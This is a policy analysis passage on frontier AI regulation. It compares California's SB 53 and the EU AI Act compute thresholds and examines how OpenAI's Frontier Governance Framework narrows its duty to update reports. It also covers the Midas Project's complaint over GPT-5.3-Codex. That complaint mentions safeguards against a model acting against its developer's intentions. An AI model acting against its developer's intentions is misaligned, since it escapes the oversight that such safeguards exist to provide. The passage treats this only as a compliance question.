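The problem will probably grow as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency increases sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The first figure is far below the state threshold, and the second is below the EU's as well.

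The EU is better prepared for this, partly because its threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations counts as having systemic risk in the EU, but it isn't a frontier model in California. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But a low threshold can cover too many models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years.

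Thresholds based on computation still have a practical advantage because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so it can tell early whether the law will apply. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can predict if a model will meet the definition and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A threshold based on test scores would follow capability more closely, but developers would find it harder to predict whether a model will meet it, because nobody knows a model's scores before training it.

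### How OpenAI applies these laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It is OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

The new framework never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The closest equivalent is its rules for updating reports on models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update a report if, for example, further training materially changes a model's capabilities. OpenAI might argue that this amounts to a test for California too, but the document doesn't make clear which updates would lead to a new transparency report there. The company will probably have to be clearer once New York's law takes effect.

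OpenAI's version of the six-month rule is also looser than the Code's. Under the Code, a developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools "have not changed". OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and leaves out tendencies and access to tools.

Suppose OpenAI lets a model send emails on a user's behalf but does not retrain it. This exception in the Code would not apply, because the model's access to tools has changed. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could decide that the model's capabilities were materially the same and not update the report. Its general duty to update might still apply if the new feature materially increased the risk. Including the word "materially" is reasonable, since no one benefits from a new report after a trivial change. OpenAI's reason for leaving out the other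 two kinds of change is less clear, because either can make a model more dangerous.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows why such wording can matter. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

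OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability.

The Midas Project's reading of the text is the plainer one, but OpenAI's explanation of what it meant is plausible. SB 53 may also partly protect the company, because its ban on misleading statements about a framework exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general enforces the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), so a watchdog's accusation does not by itself lead to a penalty.

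OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets SB 53's requirement. Promises made only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore no longer be enforceable in the same way. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without listing what each level of risk requires, so a similar complaint about a later model would be harder to prove.
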